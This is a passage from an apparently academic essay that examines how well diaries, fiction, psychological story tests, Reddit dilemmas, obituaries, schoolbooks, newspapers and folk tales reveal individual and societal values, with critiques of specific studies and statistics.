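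This weakens the case for choice blindness, but it may not explain Hall and colleagues' results. In a second experiment with 23 people and photographs of faces, participants later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported. When Hall and colleagues questioned their own participants afterwards, few said they had suspected anything. Choosing a photograph also differs from defending a moral opinion, and nobody seems to have measured participants' pupils in the moral version.

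Lasting changes are harder to attribute to politeness. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked their 140 participants about the same issues a week later, and the participants' opinions were still closer to the false answers than before. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers about religion, including whether there is life after death. The participants' later religious attitudes moved toward the false answers by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Some may have noticed the change and wanted to seem consistent, but others probably came to hold the view they had defended.

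Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, distinguish two interpretations of a participant who defends a reversed answer. She may be wrong about what she thinks, or she may be right about what she thinks now but not realise that she has changed her mind. They prefer the second interpretation, on which her explanation accurately reports her present opinion and she is only wrong to believe that she held it a few minutes ago.

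### Reporting a value or forming one

One view is that people who are asked what they value report a value they already hold, with some error. Another is that the question helps create the value, because people work out an answer from whatever comes to mind, including the question's wording and their own earlier answers. An economics lecture by Schilbach (2020), *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, covers Nisbett and Wilson's work and research on "coherent arbitrariness", in which an arbitrary first answer shapes later answers that are consistent with it.

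| Test | If the answer reports an existing value | If the question helps to create the value |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Answers vary around one level, and their average approaches it | Answers agree if the setting is similar or the person remembers the last one |
| Change the wording but keep the meaning | Any effect is an error, and should be small if the person knows the value well | Each wording may produce its own answer, with none more correct than the others |
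| Show a false record of an earlier answer | The person rejects it or soon returns to their old view | The person may adopt it and keep it |

Suppose we ask a man every month to rate how important privacy is to him, from 1 to 10. In some months the question mentions his medical records, and in others it mentions terrorism. His ratings average 8 with the first wording and 5 with the second. If he already holds a settled value, at least one of these averages is wrong, and he might be able to tell us which when he sees them both. If he forms his answer each time he is asked, seeing both may only prompt him to form another, say 6.

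Consistent answers alone do not show that someone already held a view. The man might give an 8 every time he reads about medical records because he builds the same answer from the same material. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that whether people store or construct an attitude implies little about how stable it is. Showing people false records of their answers is a better test, but the results are mixed. In most of the experiments, people rejected around half of the reversals, as expected if they already held those views, but some of those who accepted a reversal kept the new view for at least a week.

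Each view is probably right about some answers. The working father surely knew that he loved his children before anyone asked. But he may never have compared his family with his career until his firm's newsletter invited him to write about what comes first in his life. If so, "my family comes first" is sincere, but it expresses a ranking he formed while writing, and it does little to explain why he worked seventy hours a week in earlier years.

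A reader should find out what prompted a text. A diarist who returns to the same concern for twenty years, unprompted and in different moods, gives better evidence of a lasting value than someone who mentions it once in reply to a question. If she often rereads her old entries, though, some of that consistency may come from the rereading.

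## Reading values out of stories

Stories are hard to use as evidence of their authors' values because they depict conduct that the authors may condemn, and good authors often condemn it without saying so. While a diarist who returns to the same concern for twenty years is at least writing about herself, a crime novelist may write about murderers for just as long, and readers don't conclude that she approves of murder.

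### Character, narrator, author and reader

In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the literary critic Wayne Booth distinguished the narrator, the implied author and the real author, whom readers tend to confuse. The narrator is the voice that tells the story, and may be unreliable. The implied author is the person a reader infers from the choices that shaped the story, such as what to include and how to end. The real author may be quite different from the implied author, for example because she wrote for money or has since changed her mind.

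Here is a short invented story to try this on.

> My brother Colin had our mother's spaniel put down the week after her funeral. He has white carpets, and the vet only charged forty pounds. Some of the family thought he should have asked around first, but Colin is practical, and practical men built this country. At Christmas he found the lead in his coat pocket and stood in my hall holding it. I said I'd bin it for him, and I did.

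Colin put clean carpets ahead of the dog's life, although the way he stands holding the lead suggests he cared about the dog, or about his mother, more than his actions showed. The narrator values practicality and sees the lead as rubbish.

The implied author seems to disagree with the narrator. The plot does not need the lead, so she had some other reason to include it. She also gave the narrator a defence that moves from a vet's bill to building a country, which is hard to take seriously.

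The story never says that killing the spaniel was wrong, because the author relies on readers to care about the dog and make that judgement themselves. Readers who thought of an old dog as a worn-out tool would see only a man discarding something useless.

The real author may keep spaniels, or she may dislike dogs and have noticed that the magazine's readers love them. A skilled writer who doesn't care about dogs could produce this story almost as easily as one who does, so its likelihood ratio for her own values is close to 1. The story is stronger evidence of what she expected her readers to value.

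Without its last two sentences, the story could almost as easily have been written by an author who admires Colin as by one who doesn't. A reader would then have to look at her other work. If her unsentimental characters keep ending up alone in their hallways, the pattern is less likely to be an accident.

### When readers refuse to go along

The narrator claims that Colin was merely being practical, but most readers will not accept this as true. Philosophers have studied a related refusal, called imaginative resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the idea to a 1757 essay by David Hume. Hume could happily read about princesses who fetch water from the spring, but he could not enjoy a poem that described vicious conduct without any sign of blame, and the missing blame bothered him more than the vice.

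The standard modern example comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. In the story, Giselda kills her baby, and the narrator adds that she did the right thing because the baby was a girl. Readers will accept flying cars and talking mice on an author's word, but they won't accept this verdict. Tamar Gendler, who set out the puzzle in 2000, described a "doubling of the narrator", in which readers stop treating the verdict as a fact about the fictional world and start hearing it as the opinion of somebody they can disagree with. The spaniel story's author wants this effect, but it would ruin the Giselda story for an author who sincerely approved of what she did.

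The refusal reveals different things about readers depending on why it happens. Gendler argued that readers could imagine Giselda being right but are unwilling to. People learn things about real life from realistic fiction, such as the symptoms of a disease from a hospital novel, and here they suspect that the author wants them to come away believing that killing girls is acceptable. Walton thought that readers are unable to imagine it, because they cannot conceive of acts being right or wrong for reasons other than the ones they accept. Franzén's *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance* argues that our actual feelings govern whether we accept an evaluative claim, in fiction as in life. On all three accounts, a reader's resistance reveals a moral view she held before opening the book.

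Kim, Kneer and Stuart concluded from their experiments in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance* that resistance depends on how weird a claim is, whether or not the claim is evaluative. Readers also balk at a story that describes a five-fingered maple leaf as oval, which has nothing to do with their values. Some of the resistance to Giselda may therefore be a reaction to strangeness, which would make it weaker evidence of what readers value.

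The encyclopedia describes two studies by Liao and colleagues (2014), which found that readers' resistance to the same morally deviant claim also depends on the story's genre. A reader who accepts infanticide in an Aztec myth may reject it in a novel set in Ohio. Her values are the same for both books, but she has different ideas about what a reader should accept in each genre.

Readers can also go along with a story's judgement because they never considered it. Bradford Skow gives the example of *My Side of the Mountain*, a 1959 children's novel in which a fourteen-year-old runs away to live in a hollow tree. Months later his father finds him, admires the arrangement and goes home the next day. Skow did not object when he first read this, and he suspects that most readers don't, although many would call it poor parenting if asked. A reader's refusal to accept a story's judgement is therefore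 better evidence of her values than her acceptance.

Even a viewer's refusal to side with a character may express an attitude she would reject if she noticed it. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences side with wicked men such as Walter White, the drug manufacturer in *Breaking Bad*, but resist siding with comparably wicked women, because the women also break expectations about their gender.

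An author who expects readers to resist part of a story usually tries to overcome that resistance, for example by explaining that Giselda's town enslaves its girls. This helps us infer the values of an old text's readers, whom nobody can now question. If an author praises a man for beating his servant and doesn't defend him, she presumably thought her readers would need no defence. But one such story is weak evidence, because she could be wrong about her readers or trying to shock them.

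### Motive coding

Some psychologists show a person an ambiguous picture, ask for a story about it, and score the concerns that come up. This method hardly depends on what the writer endorses. It descends from the Thematic Apperception Test, which Henry Murray published in 1943, and its modern form is the picture-story exercise. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) gave 150 students in New Zealand four of the standard pictures: a boxer, women in a laboratory, a couple by a river and a nightclub. The students had five minutes for each story and had to describe what the people were thinking, feeling and wishing for.

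Coders traditionally look for three motives: achievement (a concern with doing something well), affiliation (a concern with friendly relations), and power (a concern with having an effect on other people). A coder would score a student's story for achievement if one of the women in the laboratory is repeating an experiment for the ninth time because she can't bear a sloppy result, and for affiliation if she is worrying that her friend hasn't forgiven her for breaking a flask.

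The method assumes that people fill an ambiguous picture with whatever preoccupies them, so it makes little difference whether a story presents a character as a heroine or a warning. On this assumption, a student who keeps inventing bullies is showing a concern with power even if every bully comes to a bad end. A motive in this sense differs from a value because the writer may disapprove of it or may never have noticed it in himself.

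In *How Do Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives Differ?* (1989), David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that motives scored from stories and self-reported motives predict different behaviour. Story scores predict what people keep doing over long periods without being directed, while self-reports predict how people respond when they face a particular choice. If this is right, a man whose stories are full of people perfecting things may keep returning to his work year after year, even though he says his family comes first. What he says about his family would predict his answer when his manager offers him a posting in Singapore. Both measures could be accurate even though they seem to contradict each other.

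William Spangler tested part of this claim in 1992 by combining results from 105 articles on the achievement motive. On average, story scores and questionnaires both predicted outcomes modestly, with story scores doing somewhat better. Story scores best predicted outcomes such as career success when the work itself was rewarding, while questionnaires predicted best when the incentives came from other people. This roughly matches the pattern McClelland and his colleagues described, although the analysis covers only one motive.

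Critics objected that the story scores are unreliable. A person's score on one picture is often a poor predictor of their score on the next, and scores can change a good deal when the person retakes the test. In the standard theory of testing, a score's correlation with any other measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A reliability of 0.36 would therefore limit every correlation to 0.6, and a reliability near zero would make the scores useless.

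One reply is that expressing a motive temporarily satisfies it. Somebody who has just written a story about winning a boxing match may write the next one about friendship, and the total over several stories can still reflect how strong each motive is. This could be true, but it is uncomfortably convenient because it makes inconsistency a prediction of the theory. Another reply is that people asked for imaginative stories try not to repeat themselves. This is easier to check, and in 1977 David Winter and Abigail Stewart found that scores were more stable when they told people on the second occasion not to worry about whether their stories resembled the first ones.

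Spangler's results also count against the strongest version of the objection, that the scores are pure noise, because noise would not predict career success. But the scores are still too imprecise to describe one person from four stories.

### Life stories and questionnaire values

A story about one's own life should be a more direct source, since the writer lived through the events and chose which ones to tell. Fischer and colleagues tested this with two groups of psychology students, mostly around 19 years old. In 2019 they asked 106 students to describe a positive experience that had influenced them and a great challenge they had faced. In 2020 they asked another 152 to imagine a new friend they could be completely honest with, and to describe the seven memories most central to their life story. The first group wrote about 490 words each and the second about 2,000.

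The students then filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and a program counted words from the Personal Values Dictionary in what they had written. Fischer and colleagues did the same with the 150 students who wrote picture stories. The table gives the correlation between how often people used words for a value and how highly they rated it.

| Value | Two memories | Seven memories | Picture stories |
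|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stimulation | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hedonism | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Achievement | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Power | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Security | 0.05 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Tradition | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Conformity | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Benevolence | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Universalism | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

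Fischer and colleagues call the correlations from life stories "small but consistent". The average of 0.12 is small, since it means that word counts account for 1 to 2% of the differences in people's ratings. The consistency is doubtful, because the values with the highest correlations for two memories were mostly different from those for seven, and achievement went from slightly negative to one of the highest. In a group of 106 people, chance alone often produces correlations as large as any in the first column.

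The figures also come from raw counts, and the second group's texts ranged from 135 to 7,177 words. A longer text contains more words for every value. When the researchers adjusted for how many value words each person used, that group's average fell from 0.12 to 0.08.

Word counts from the picture stories showed practically no relationship with the questionnaire. McClelland and his colleagues would expect this if stories and self-reports measure different things, but we would see the same result if the word counts measured nothing. The study can't separate these explanations, because it recorded no behaviour for the counts to predict and did not use the usual motive coding.

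Averages over whole groups were more informative. Benevolence came first in the questionnaire and in all three kinds of story. Achievement came second in the stories about two memories but only fifth in the same students' ratings. The researchers had asked these students for a great challenge, but that is probably not the only reason, because achievement also ranked third in the seven memories and second in the picture stories, where nobody had asked for one. Fischer and colleagues suggest that success is on the minds of university students, and that life stories often revolve around solving problems. The second suggestion would apply to writers of any age, because a plot needs an obstacle, and a person who overcomes one will use words for achievement whether or not they value it much. Universalism, by contrast, was less prominent in the stories than in the ratings. The students who wrote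 seven memories rated it third but used more than five times as many benevolence words as universalism words, perhaps because few people have a memorable story about caring for all humanity.

Fischer and colleagues also checked whether the values in the stories formed Schwartz's circle. They used multidimensional scaling, which maps values so that two are close together if the same people tend to score high on both. The questionnaires produced roughly the expected map. The maps from the stories resembled it passably overall, but many values were in the wrong places. In the first group, achievement and power were almost at opposite ends of one dimension, although they are neighbours on the circle. In the second, tradition and security were far apart, and power was close to benevolence, which it should oppose.

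Their explanation is that the questionnaire measures value traits, while a story describes one situation and may be closer to a value state. Suppose a woman writes about winning a scholarship and then about nursing her grandmother. Each episode serves one value, perhaps at the expense of the other, but a program that adds her stories together gives her high scores for both achievement and benevolence. If many people write like this, values from opposite sides of the circle will appear close together on the map.

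Mapping each story separately could test the explanation, but the study's data did not allow this. Alternatively, the counts may be too noisy to form a clear pattern, which the weak correlations in the table make hard to rule out.

### Dilemmas told to strangers

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The teller is at once a character, the narrator and the author. Unlike life stories written for researchers, these stories come with readers' reactions.

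Readers choose from a fixed set of verdicts, which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists in its instructions to language models. They can blame the teller, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the teller has left out details that would decide the matter. The last verdict is unusually useful here because it records that a reader noticed a gap in the story.

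People who tell a story reveal something about their values by what they present as a conflict. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) includes summaries of several posts. In one, a student sees a classmate using a hidden phone in an exam and tells the professor, then feels both justified and conflicted. Someone who cared only about the rules would have had no reason to ask about it. In another, the narrator's former fiancée expects the narrator to keep her cat for another eight months while she works abroad. The narrator weighs an obligation to her against a wish to be rid of a reminder of their past. The cat's welfare comes up mainly when the narrator mentions feeling unprepared to look after it.

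Narrators also reveal their values in how they argue their case. The student mentions that the classmate never takes notes and often plays games in class. These details have no bearing on whether the classmate cheated, but they make him less sympathetic. The student evidently expects readers to think less of lazy people.

*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) found that these dilemmas typically combine two topics, as when a quarrel about a wedding is also about money. Similar words could have different moral meanings depending on the pair of topics, which is another reason to distrust simple word counts.

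*A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin et al., 2025) analysed about 369,000 posts and 11 million comments from the forum. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe one another because of their relationship, which moral psychologists had rather neglected. Readers were most likely to condemn the person telling the story when the dilemma was about honesty. Failures of relational duty came up more often between people who were close, and politeness came up more often between people who were not. A survey of 510 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, suggested that the findings were not peculiar to Reddit.

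Condemnation rates don't show whether the forum's readers value honesty above loyalty to family and friends, because the rates depend on which cases people post. Someone who plainly did nothing wrong has little reason to ask, and someone who plainly did something terrible may prefer not to. If people post about fairly serious lies but trivial family quarrels, readers will condemn the liars more often even if they care equally about honesty and loyalty. To compare the two values, a researcher would need a post in which the teller had to lie to protect a relative.

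The verdicts may also influence one another, since readers can see earlier comments before they decide. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) surveyed people about posts from the forum, asking for their decision and how confident they were in it. The study concludes that a group's certainty helps to shape such judgements. A thousand matching verdicts may therefore represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Readers also judge the events as the teller described them, so the verdicts are better evidence of the readers' values than of how the teller behaved.

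### Learning values from protagonists

In 2016, the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed that machines could learn a culture's values from its stories. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) wrote that people have no user manual for a machine to scan but do have collected works of fiction, whose protagonists can be seen as "enacting the values of the culture to which they belong". He also noted that stories have an advantage over watching people because they can report what a character is thinking.

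*Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), from Georgia Tech, describes a system called Quixote. An earlier program, Scheherazade, collected many people's accounts of an everyday errand and combined them into a map of the normal sequences of events. Quixote turned this map into rewards for a simulated robot, which then learned by trial and error. A robot that aimed only to fetch a prescription quickly would find that robbing the pharmacy was fastest. With Quixote's rewards, it earned more by waiting in line and paying, as the people in the stories did.

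The scheme assumes that protagonists behave acceptably. That was reasonable for Quixote because the researchers asked people to write stories about ordinary errands, and protagonists in such stories seldom steal. The assumption fails for much of the fiction that people choose to read or watch, including *Breaking Bad*.

Even stories with virtuous heroes are a distorted record of normal conduct. Riedl noted that all stories worth telling are in some sense outliers. A newspaper's account of a bank robbery leaves out whatever is common to all bank robberies, because readers already know it. Riedl suggested that when a story treats an event as surprising, we can sometimes infer that the opposite is normal. If a story treats a man's return of a lost wallet as remarkable, its author presumably thinks that most people would have kept it. But this tells us only what she expects of people, and the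 attention she gives the man suggests that she admires returning the wallet.

In a remark quoted in a forum post about the paper, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating the stories. The system had acquired a ranking of actions without a general standard, so it would not necessarily apply the same ranking outside the pharmacy.

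Later work avoided the problem of the wicked protagonist by using a story that makes clear which character behaves badly. *Goofus & Gallant* is a long-running comic strip in an American children's magazine in which Gallant handles each situation properly and Goofus handles it badly. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues trained programs on the strip to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. The strip does not always name the rule involved, so *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (2022) added descriptions, written by paid workers, of the social norm each character had kept or broken. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) includes both tasks and uses the pictures as well as the words.

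The editors of this strip built their endorsement into the two characters, so it is always clear which behaviour they approve of. A program that can pick out Gallant has learned how those editors thought children ought to behave. That is a stated ideal, and it may differ from how the editors or the children actually behaved. The story about the spaniel has no such clear endorsement, because the only judgement in it comes from the narrator, who is wrong.

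## From texts to the values of a society

Researchers often try to infer what a whole society values by averaging over thousands or millions of texts. Averaging doesn't remove distortions that most of the texts share, and these usually come from who writes, what the genre requires, and which texts people keep and circulate.

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 1,000 want to save a newt pond and 9,000 would rather build homes on it. One in 20 of the pond's defenders writes to the local newspaper, compared with one in 300 of the others, so the editor receives 50 letters for the pond and 30 for the homes. To be fair, the editor prints 20 of each. A historian who reads the printed letters a century later will conclude that the town was evenly divided. Because letters to the editor are mostly complaints, she will also read a lot about the pond and parking but nothing about feeding children,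 which almost everyone in the town cares about more and nobody disputes.

If the historian knew how often each side wrote and how many letters the editor threw away, she could correct the count. Each printed letter for the newts would stand for 50 adults, and each one for the homes for 450. Researchers rarely know these rates and can't recover them from the letters.

### A few people write most of it

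The gap between those who write and those who don't is much wider on social media than in this town. *Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel, 2024) reviews research on how this gap distorts people's impressions of what others think, and cites a finding that the most active 10% of American Twitter users produced 97% of the political posts. If so, the average user in that group wrote about 290 times as many political posts as the average user outside it, and has proportionally more influence on any count of those posts.

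This matters more because prolific users tend to hold more extreme views than everyone else, according to Robertson and her colleagues. Platforms select further by showing people the posts that attract the most reaction. Someone who reads these posts may conclude that most people are angrier and more divided than they are, and a researcher who counts them can make the same mistake.

Counting each user once would reduce the problem, but it would not reveal the values of people who never post about politics. They may be silent because they care about other things.

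### What an obituary has to mention

Far more people get an obituary than write about politics. In *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025) analysed American notices from 1998 to 2024 on Legacy.com. The site reportedly hosts obituaries for about 70% of deaths in the United States. Even so, obituaries over-represent men, the wealthy, and people with access to newspapers or memorial sites.

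The obituaries average 175 words. Markowitz and colleagues searched each one for words in the Personal Values Dictionary, the list built around Schwartz's ten values. They found at least one tradition word in 80.17% of the obituaries and at least one benevolence word in 75.73%. Words for universalism appeared in 36%, self-direction in 30%, hedonism in 28%, and each of the other values in less than a quarter. They conclude that obituaries indicate what American society values in a life.

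Their own examples of scored words suggest a different explanation for some of these figures.

| Example from the study | Scored words | Value | Why an obituary might contain them anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| "devoted wife and mother" | wife, mother | Benevolence | Obituaries identify people by their relatives |
| "proudly served in the U.S. Navy" | served | Conformity | It is the standard verb for military service, which was compulsory for many men |
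| "During her strong and courageous fight" | strong, fight | Power | People commonly describe a serious illness as a fight |
| "mental and physical health challenges" | health | Security | She was ill |
| "surviving" | surviving | Security | Obituaries list the relatives who are still alive |

A death notice might read: "Helen Pruitt, a wife and mother, died on Tuesday after a long fight with cancer. She served on the library board. Surviving are two sons." This notice would score for benevolence, power, conformity and security, even though her sons mentioned only her family, her illness and her place on the library board. They did not say what she valued or what they admired in her.

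Genre also affects which values are missing. Families seldom praise the dead for dominating other people, so the rarity of power words is weak evidence that Americans don't value power.

In response to this kind of worry, Markowitz and colleagues argue that obituaries have a consistent structure, so researchers can attribute differences to content rather than form. This is a fair defence of comparing obituaries with each other, as long as everyone's obituary follows the same form. It doesn't support the claim that tradition and benevolence come first, because that claim compares words for different values, and the form calls for some of those words more than others. They also correlated ten common themes, such as education and military service, with the value scores. No correlation exceeded 0.294, and they conclude that the themes are independent of the values. But a single stock word like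 "surviving" could raise a score without belonging to any of these themes.

Even comparisons between groups need care. The largest difference between men and women was in conformity, where men scored higher (a correlation of 0.136). The researchers attribute this to words such as "served", "law" and "directions", which they associate with military service, civic involvement and professional discipline. Men of some generations were much more likely than women to have been in the armed forces, so the difference may reflect what they did more than what their families admired. "Directions" could also refer to directions to the cemetery for mourners.

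Obituaries record fairly directly what families consider fit to say about the dead in public. When a family adds to the usual wording, for instance by writing that a man spread happiness and laughter, the addition is evidence of the ideals the family expects readers to share.

### Changes after a crisis

Markowitz and colleagues also compared obituaries from the two months before three national crises with obituaries from the periods after them. The table gives the changes in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

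| Crisis | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 2001 | Security | −0.02 to −0.04 during the first year |
| | Tradition | +0.03 to +0.09 during the first year |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Achievement | −0.01 during the first year |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Benevolence | −0.37 over three months, −0.20 over four years |
| | Tradition | −0.35 over three months, +0.17 over four years |

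The changes after 2001 and 2008 are tiny. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.04 means that a random obituary from before the attacks would have a higher security score than one from afterwards about 51% of the time. The researchers could detect such small differences only because they had so many obituaries. A few newspapers switching from "surviving are" to "he leaves" might be enough to produce a difference this small.

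The attacks also seemed to affect New York differently. Obituaries for people who died in New York State after the attacks contained more benevolence words than those from elsewhere (d between 0.20 and 0.32). However, this comparison did not subtract the difference from before the attacks, so New Yorkers may always have used more of these words in obituaries.

The pandemic figures are larger. A d of 0.37 corresponds to about 60% in the same comparison, a noticeable shift. Markowitz and colleagues find it paradoxical that families wrote less about caring for others while communities were making sacrifices for one another. They suggest that isolation left people with fewer caring acts to describe. The drop could also reflect a change in who died, since the obituaries of older people contain fewer benevolence words. But they also contain more tradition words, so an older group of dead would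 not explain why tradition words fell at first. Restrictions on funerals might explain that fall, if notices stopped naming a church and a time for the service.

The collection of obituaries also changed at about the same time. The researchers had fewer than 29,000 for the two months before the pandemic and almost as many for its first week. The number then rose to about 230,000 a month in the second and third months, and fell to about 117,000 a month for the rest of the year. American deaths rose and fell far less than that, so the mix of sources probably changed. This may explain some of the drop in both values, which was sharpest in the months when the collection was growing fastest. But benevolence in the first week matched the earlier level, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Repeating the analysis with only the newspapers and funeral homes that supplied notices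 throughout would show how much of the drop remains.

Tradition words also became more common as daily COVID-19 deaths rose. The correlation was 0.16, so daily deaths account for less than 3% of the variation in tradition scores, although MSUToday's *MSU study* (2025), the university's announcement of the research, calls the relationship "a strong link".

### Schoolbooks and economic growth

One way to test whether a collection of texts reflects a society's values is to see whether it predicts what the society does. In *The Achieving Society*, McClelland (1961) tried this with schoolbooks. He obtained second- to fourth-grade readers from 23 countries for the 1920s and from 40 countries for the years around 1950, and randomly chose 21 stories per country. Translators put the stories into English, and his team replaced the names of people and towns to hide where each story came from. Coders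 then scored the stories for the achievement motive, as they would score stories a person made up about pictures.

McClelland measured growth by the electricity a country generated per person. Countries that already generated a lot tended to add more, so he compared each country's gain with the gain predicted from its starting level. Between 1929 and 1950, Denmark added 360 kilowatt-hours per person against a predicted 307, while Portugal added 74 against a predicted 183.

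Across 22 countries, achievement scores from the 1920s correlated at 0.53 with how far growth exceeded the prediction. Scores from around 1950 barely correlated with the same growth (0.03). McClelland took this as evidence against Marx, since it suggests the stories came before the prosperity.

The result depends on the measure of growth, because the correlation was only 0.25 when McClelland used national income. It also depends partly on the Second World War. Countries with low scores happened to suffer more damage, and adjusting for this reduces the correlation to 0.37. He objects that the adjustment goes too far, because a more motivated country would have repaired the damage faster.

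It is also unclear whose values the stories express. For Canada and South Africa, McClelland used only English-language school readers. He left out French-speaking Quebec, the Afrikaners and the black majority in South Africa, reasoning that English speakers mostly ran the government and the economy. Algerian and Tunisian schoolbooks came from Paris. Soviet school readers of the 1920s seemed designed to teach children traits that most peasants lacked.

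McClelland's one direct check was to compare the schoolbooks with stories written by students in the same countries. Across seven groups of students, the correlation between the achievement scores of the schoolbooks and the stories was −0.10. Japan's schoolbooks had the second-lowest score of the seven, yet Japanese students wrote about achievement more often than any other group. The students were mostly privileged young men from a few cities, so they may not represent their countries. McClelland nevertheless conceded that the schoolbooks might reflect something more like "national aspirations" than anybody's own motives. If they do express an ideal, a ministry might choose stories about hard work because it thinks too few adults work hard.

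In an introduction to the 1976 edition, McClelland defended the main finding but said one of the book's biggest weaknesses was that he had not considered several causes of growth together. David Winter had since found that the 1950 scores correlated at 0.39 with growth in electricity up to 1967. Kenneth Southwood had collected 22 facts about each country, such as its literacy and political unrest, and the achievement score still helped to predict growth from 1954 to 1958 when he included the four that correlated with growth. One of these was political competition, which correlated more strongly with growth (−0.57) than the achievement score did. This correlation was reversed in the earlier period, when the more democratic countries tended to grow faster. With about 40 countries and so many possible causes, some correlations of this size will arise by chance, although the achievement score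 did predict growth in two separate periods.

### A century of newspapers

Comparing one country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. In *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations*, Bardi, Calogero and Mullen (2008) chose three words for each of Schwartz's values, such as "power", "strength" and "control" for power. For every year from 1900 to 2000, they calculated what share of the pages in an online archive of American newspapers contained all three words. Then they compared each value with a behaviour they thought expressed it.

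| Value | Matching behaviour | Correlation | Strongest positive correlation with another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Military service | 0.33 | 0.85, few births outside marriage |
| Achievement | Patents | 0.35 | 0.76, films released |
| Hedonism | Alcohol consumption | 0.50 | 0.14, few deportations |
| Stimulation | Films released | 0.89 | 0.58, few births outside marriage |
| Self-direction | Voting | 0.57 | 0.44, films released |
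| Universalism | Donations to the charity United Way | 0.47 | 0.45, few births outside marriage |
| Benevolence | Few deportations | 0.48 | 0.44, voting |
| Tradition | Number of churches | 0.09 | 0.51, films released |
| Conformity | Few births outside marriage | 0.70 | 0.82, films released |
| Security | Police and guards employed | 0.76 | 0.24, alcohol consumption |

The average correlation was 0.56 for the matching pairs and 0.07 for all the others, a large difference for such a crude measure. But four of the ten values correlated more strongly with a behaviour that has no obvious connection to them than with the matching behaviour. Any two things that rise or fall steadily over a century will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Bardi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis controlling for the year. The average coefficient was still higher for the matching pairs, at 0.33 against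 0.02, so shared trends don't fully explain the result.

Some of the rest may come from what newspapers print. A page with the words "excitement", "novelty" and "thrill" could well be advertising films. In that case, the strongest correlation in the table would mean only that more films led to more film advertisements. A newspaper page holds many unrelated items, so "power", "strength" and "control" might come from a car advertisement, a boxing report and a story about the council. Because Bardi and colleagues counted pages, not words, every value would seem to rise if editors fitted more text on each page.

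Bardi and colleagues also report that the values in newspapers were related to one another much as they are in students' questionnaire answers, with a correlation of 0.93 across 55 pairs of values. Ten values form only 45 different pairs, so the other ten are apparently each value paired with itself. Those pairs would correlate perfectly in both sets and so exaggerate the agreement.

Word frequencies in newspapers and obituaries can change in opposite directions. Words about security became much more common in newspapers when the Second World War began, but slightly rarer in obituaries after the attacks of 2001. The events and word lists differ, but so do the genres, since newspapers report threats while a family writing an obituary has little reason to mention national security. Neither count alone shows whether Americans came to value safety more.

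### Folk tales and their collectors

For many societies, the only old texts are stories that people told aloud and an outsider wrote down. *Folklore* (Michalopoulos and Xue, 2019 working paper; published in revised form in a journal in 2021) uses a catalogue by the folklorist Yuri Berezkin. The catalogue records which of 2,564 motifs, or recurring images and episodes, occur in the tales of 958 groups around the world.

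To measure attitudes to cheating, Michalopoulos and Xue had several people read the motifs and classify what happens to tricksters. This measures endorsement better than counting words for trickery, because a tale in which the trickster gets caught seems meant to condemn him. Groups whose tricksters are more often punished are more trusting today. Groups whose heroes succeed at challenges are more willing to take risks, and those whose tales depict men as dominant and women as submissive tend to give women a lower position.

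The same patterns appear among the children of immigrants, who grew up under the laws and economy of a new country. This suggests that families pass the attitudes on. They may do so through stories, or they may do so in other ways and the stories only reflect the same attitudes.

Which tales survive depends heavily on who collected them. Early collectors were often missionaries or curious intellectuals. A missionary who disliked a tale in which a thief prospers might have left it out, making the group appear to punish trickery more than it did. The amount of collecting also varied. The median group has 62 motifs, while the Yeyi of Botswana have one. Michalopoulos and Xue adjust for the number of publications on each group and the date of the earliest, but this cannot recover tales that nobody wrote down. The catalogue also leaves out motifs found in only one group, which may be the most distinctive,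 and does not record how popular each tale was.

Later collectors were selective too. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* compares the stories of the Agta in the Philippines with those of other hunter-gatherers, and warns that ethnographers have concentrated on different kinds of content. Because the comparison used only stories about social norms, it can show which norms appear in such stories, but not how much of a group's storytelling is about norms.

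Storytellers also combine tales. *How oral traditions develop* discusses an Andean story about a bear who abducts a young woman. In several versions from southern Peru, the bear dies in a cauldron at her parents' house, an ending that belongs to another tale, about a condor who disguises himself as a gentleman to court a girl. A researcher who coded the bear's death as punishment for the abduction might mistake a mix of two tales for a moral judgement.

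### Values that companies declare

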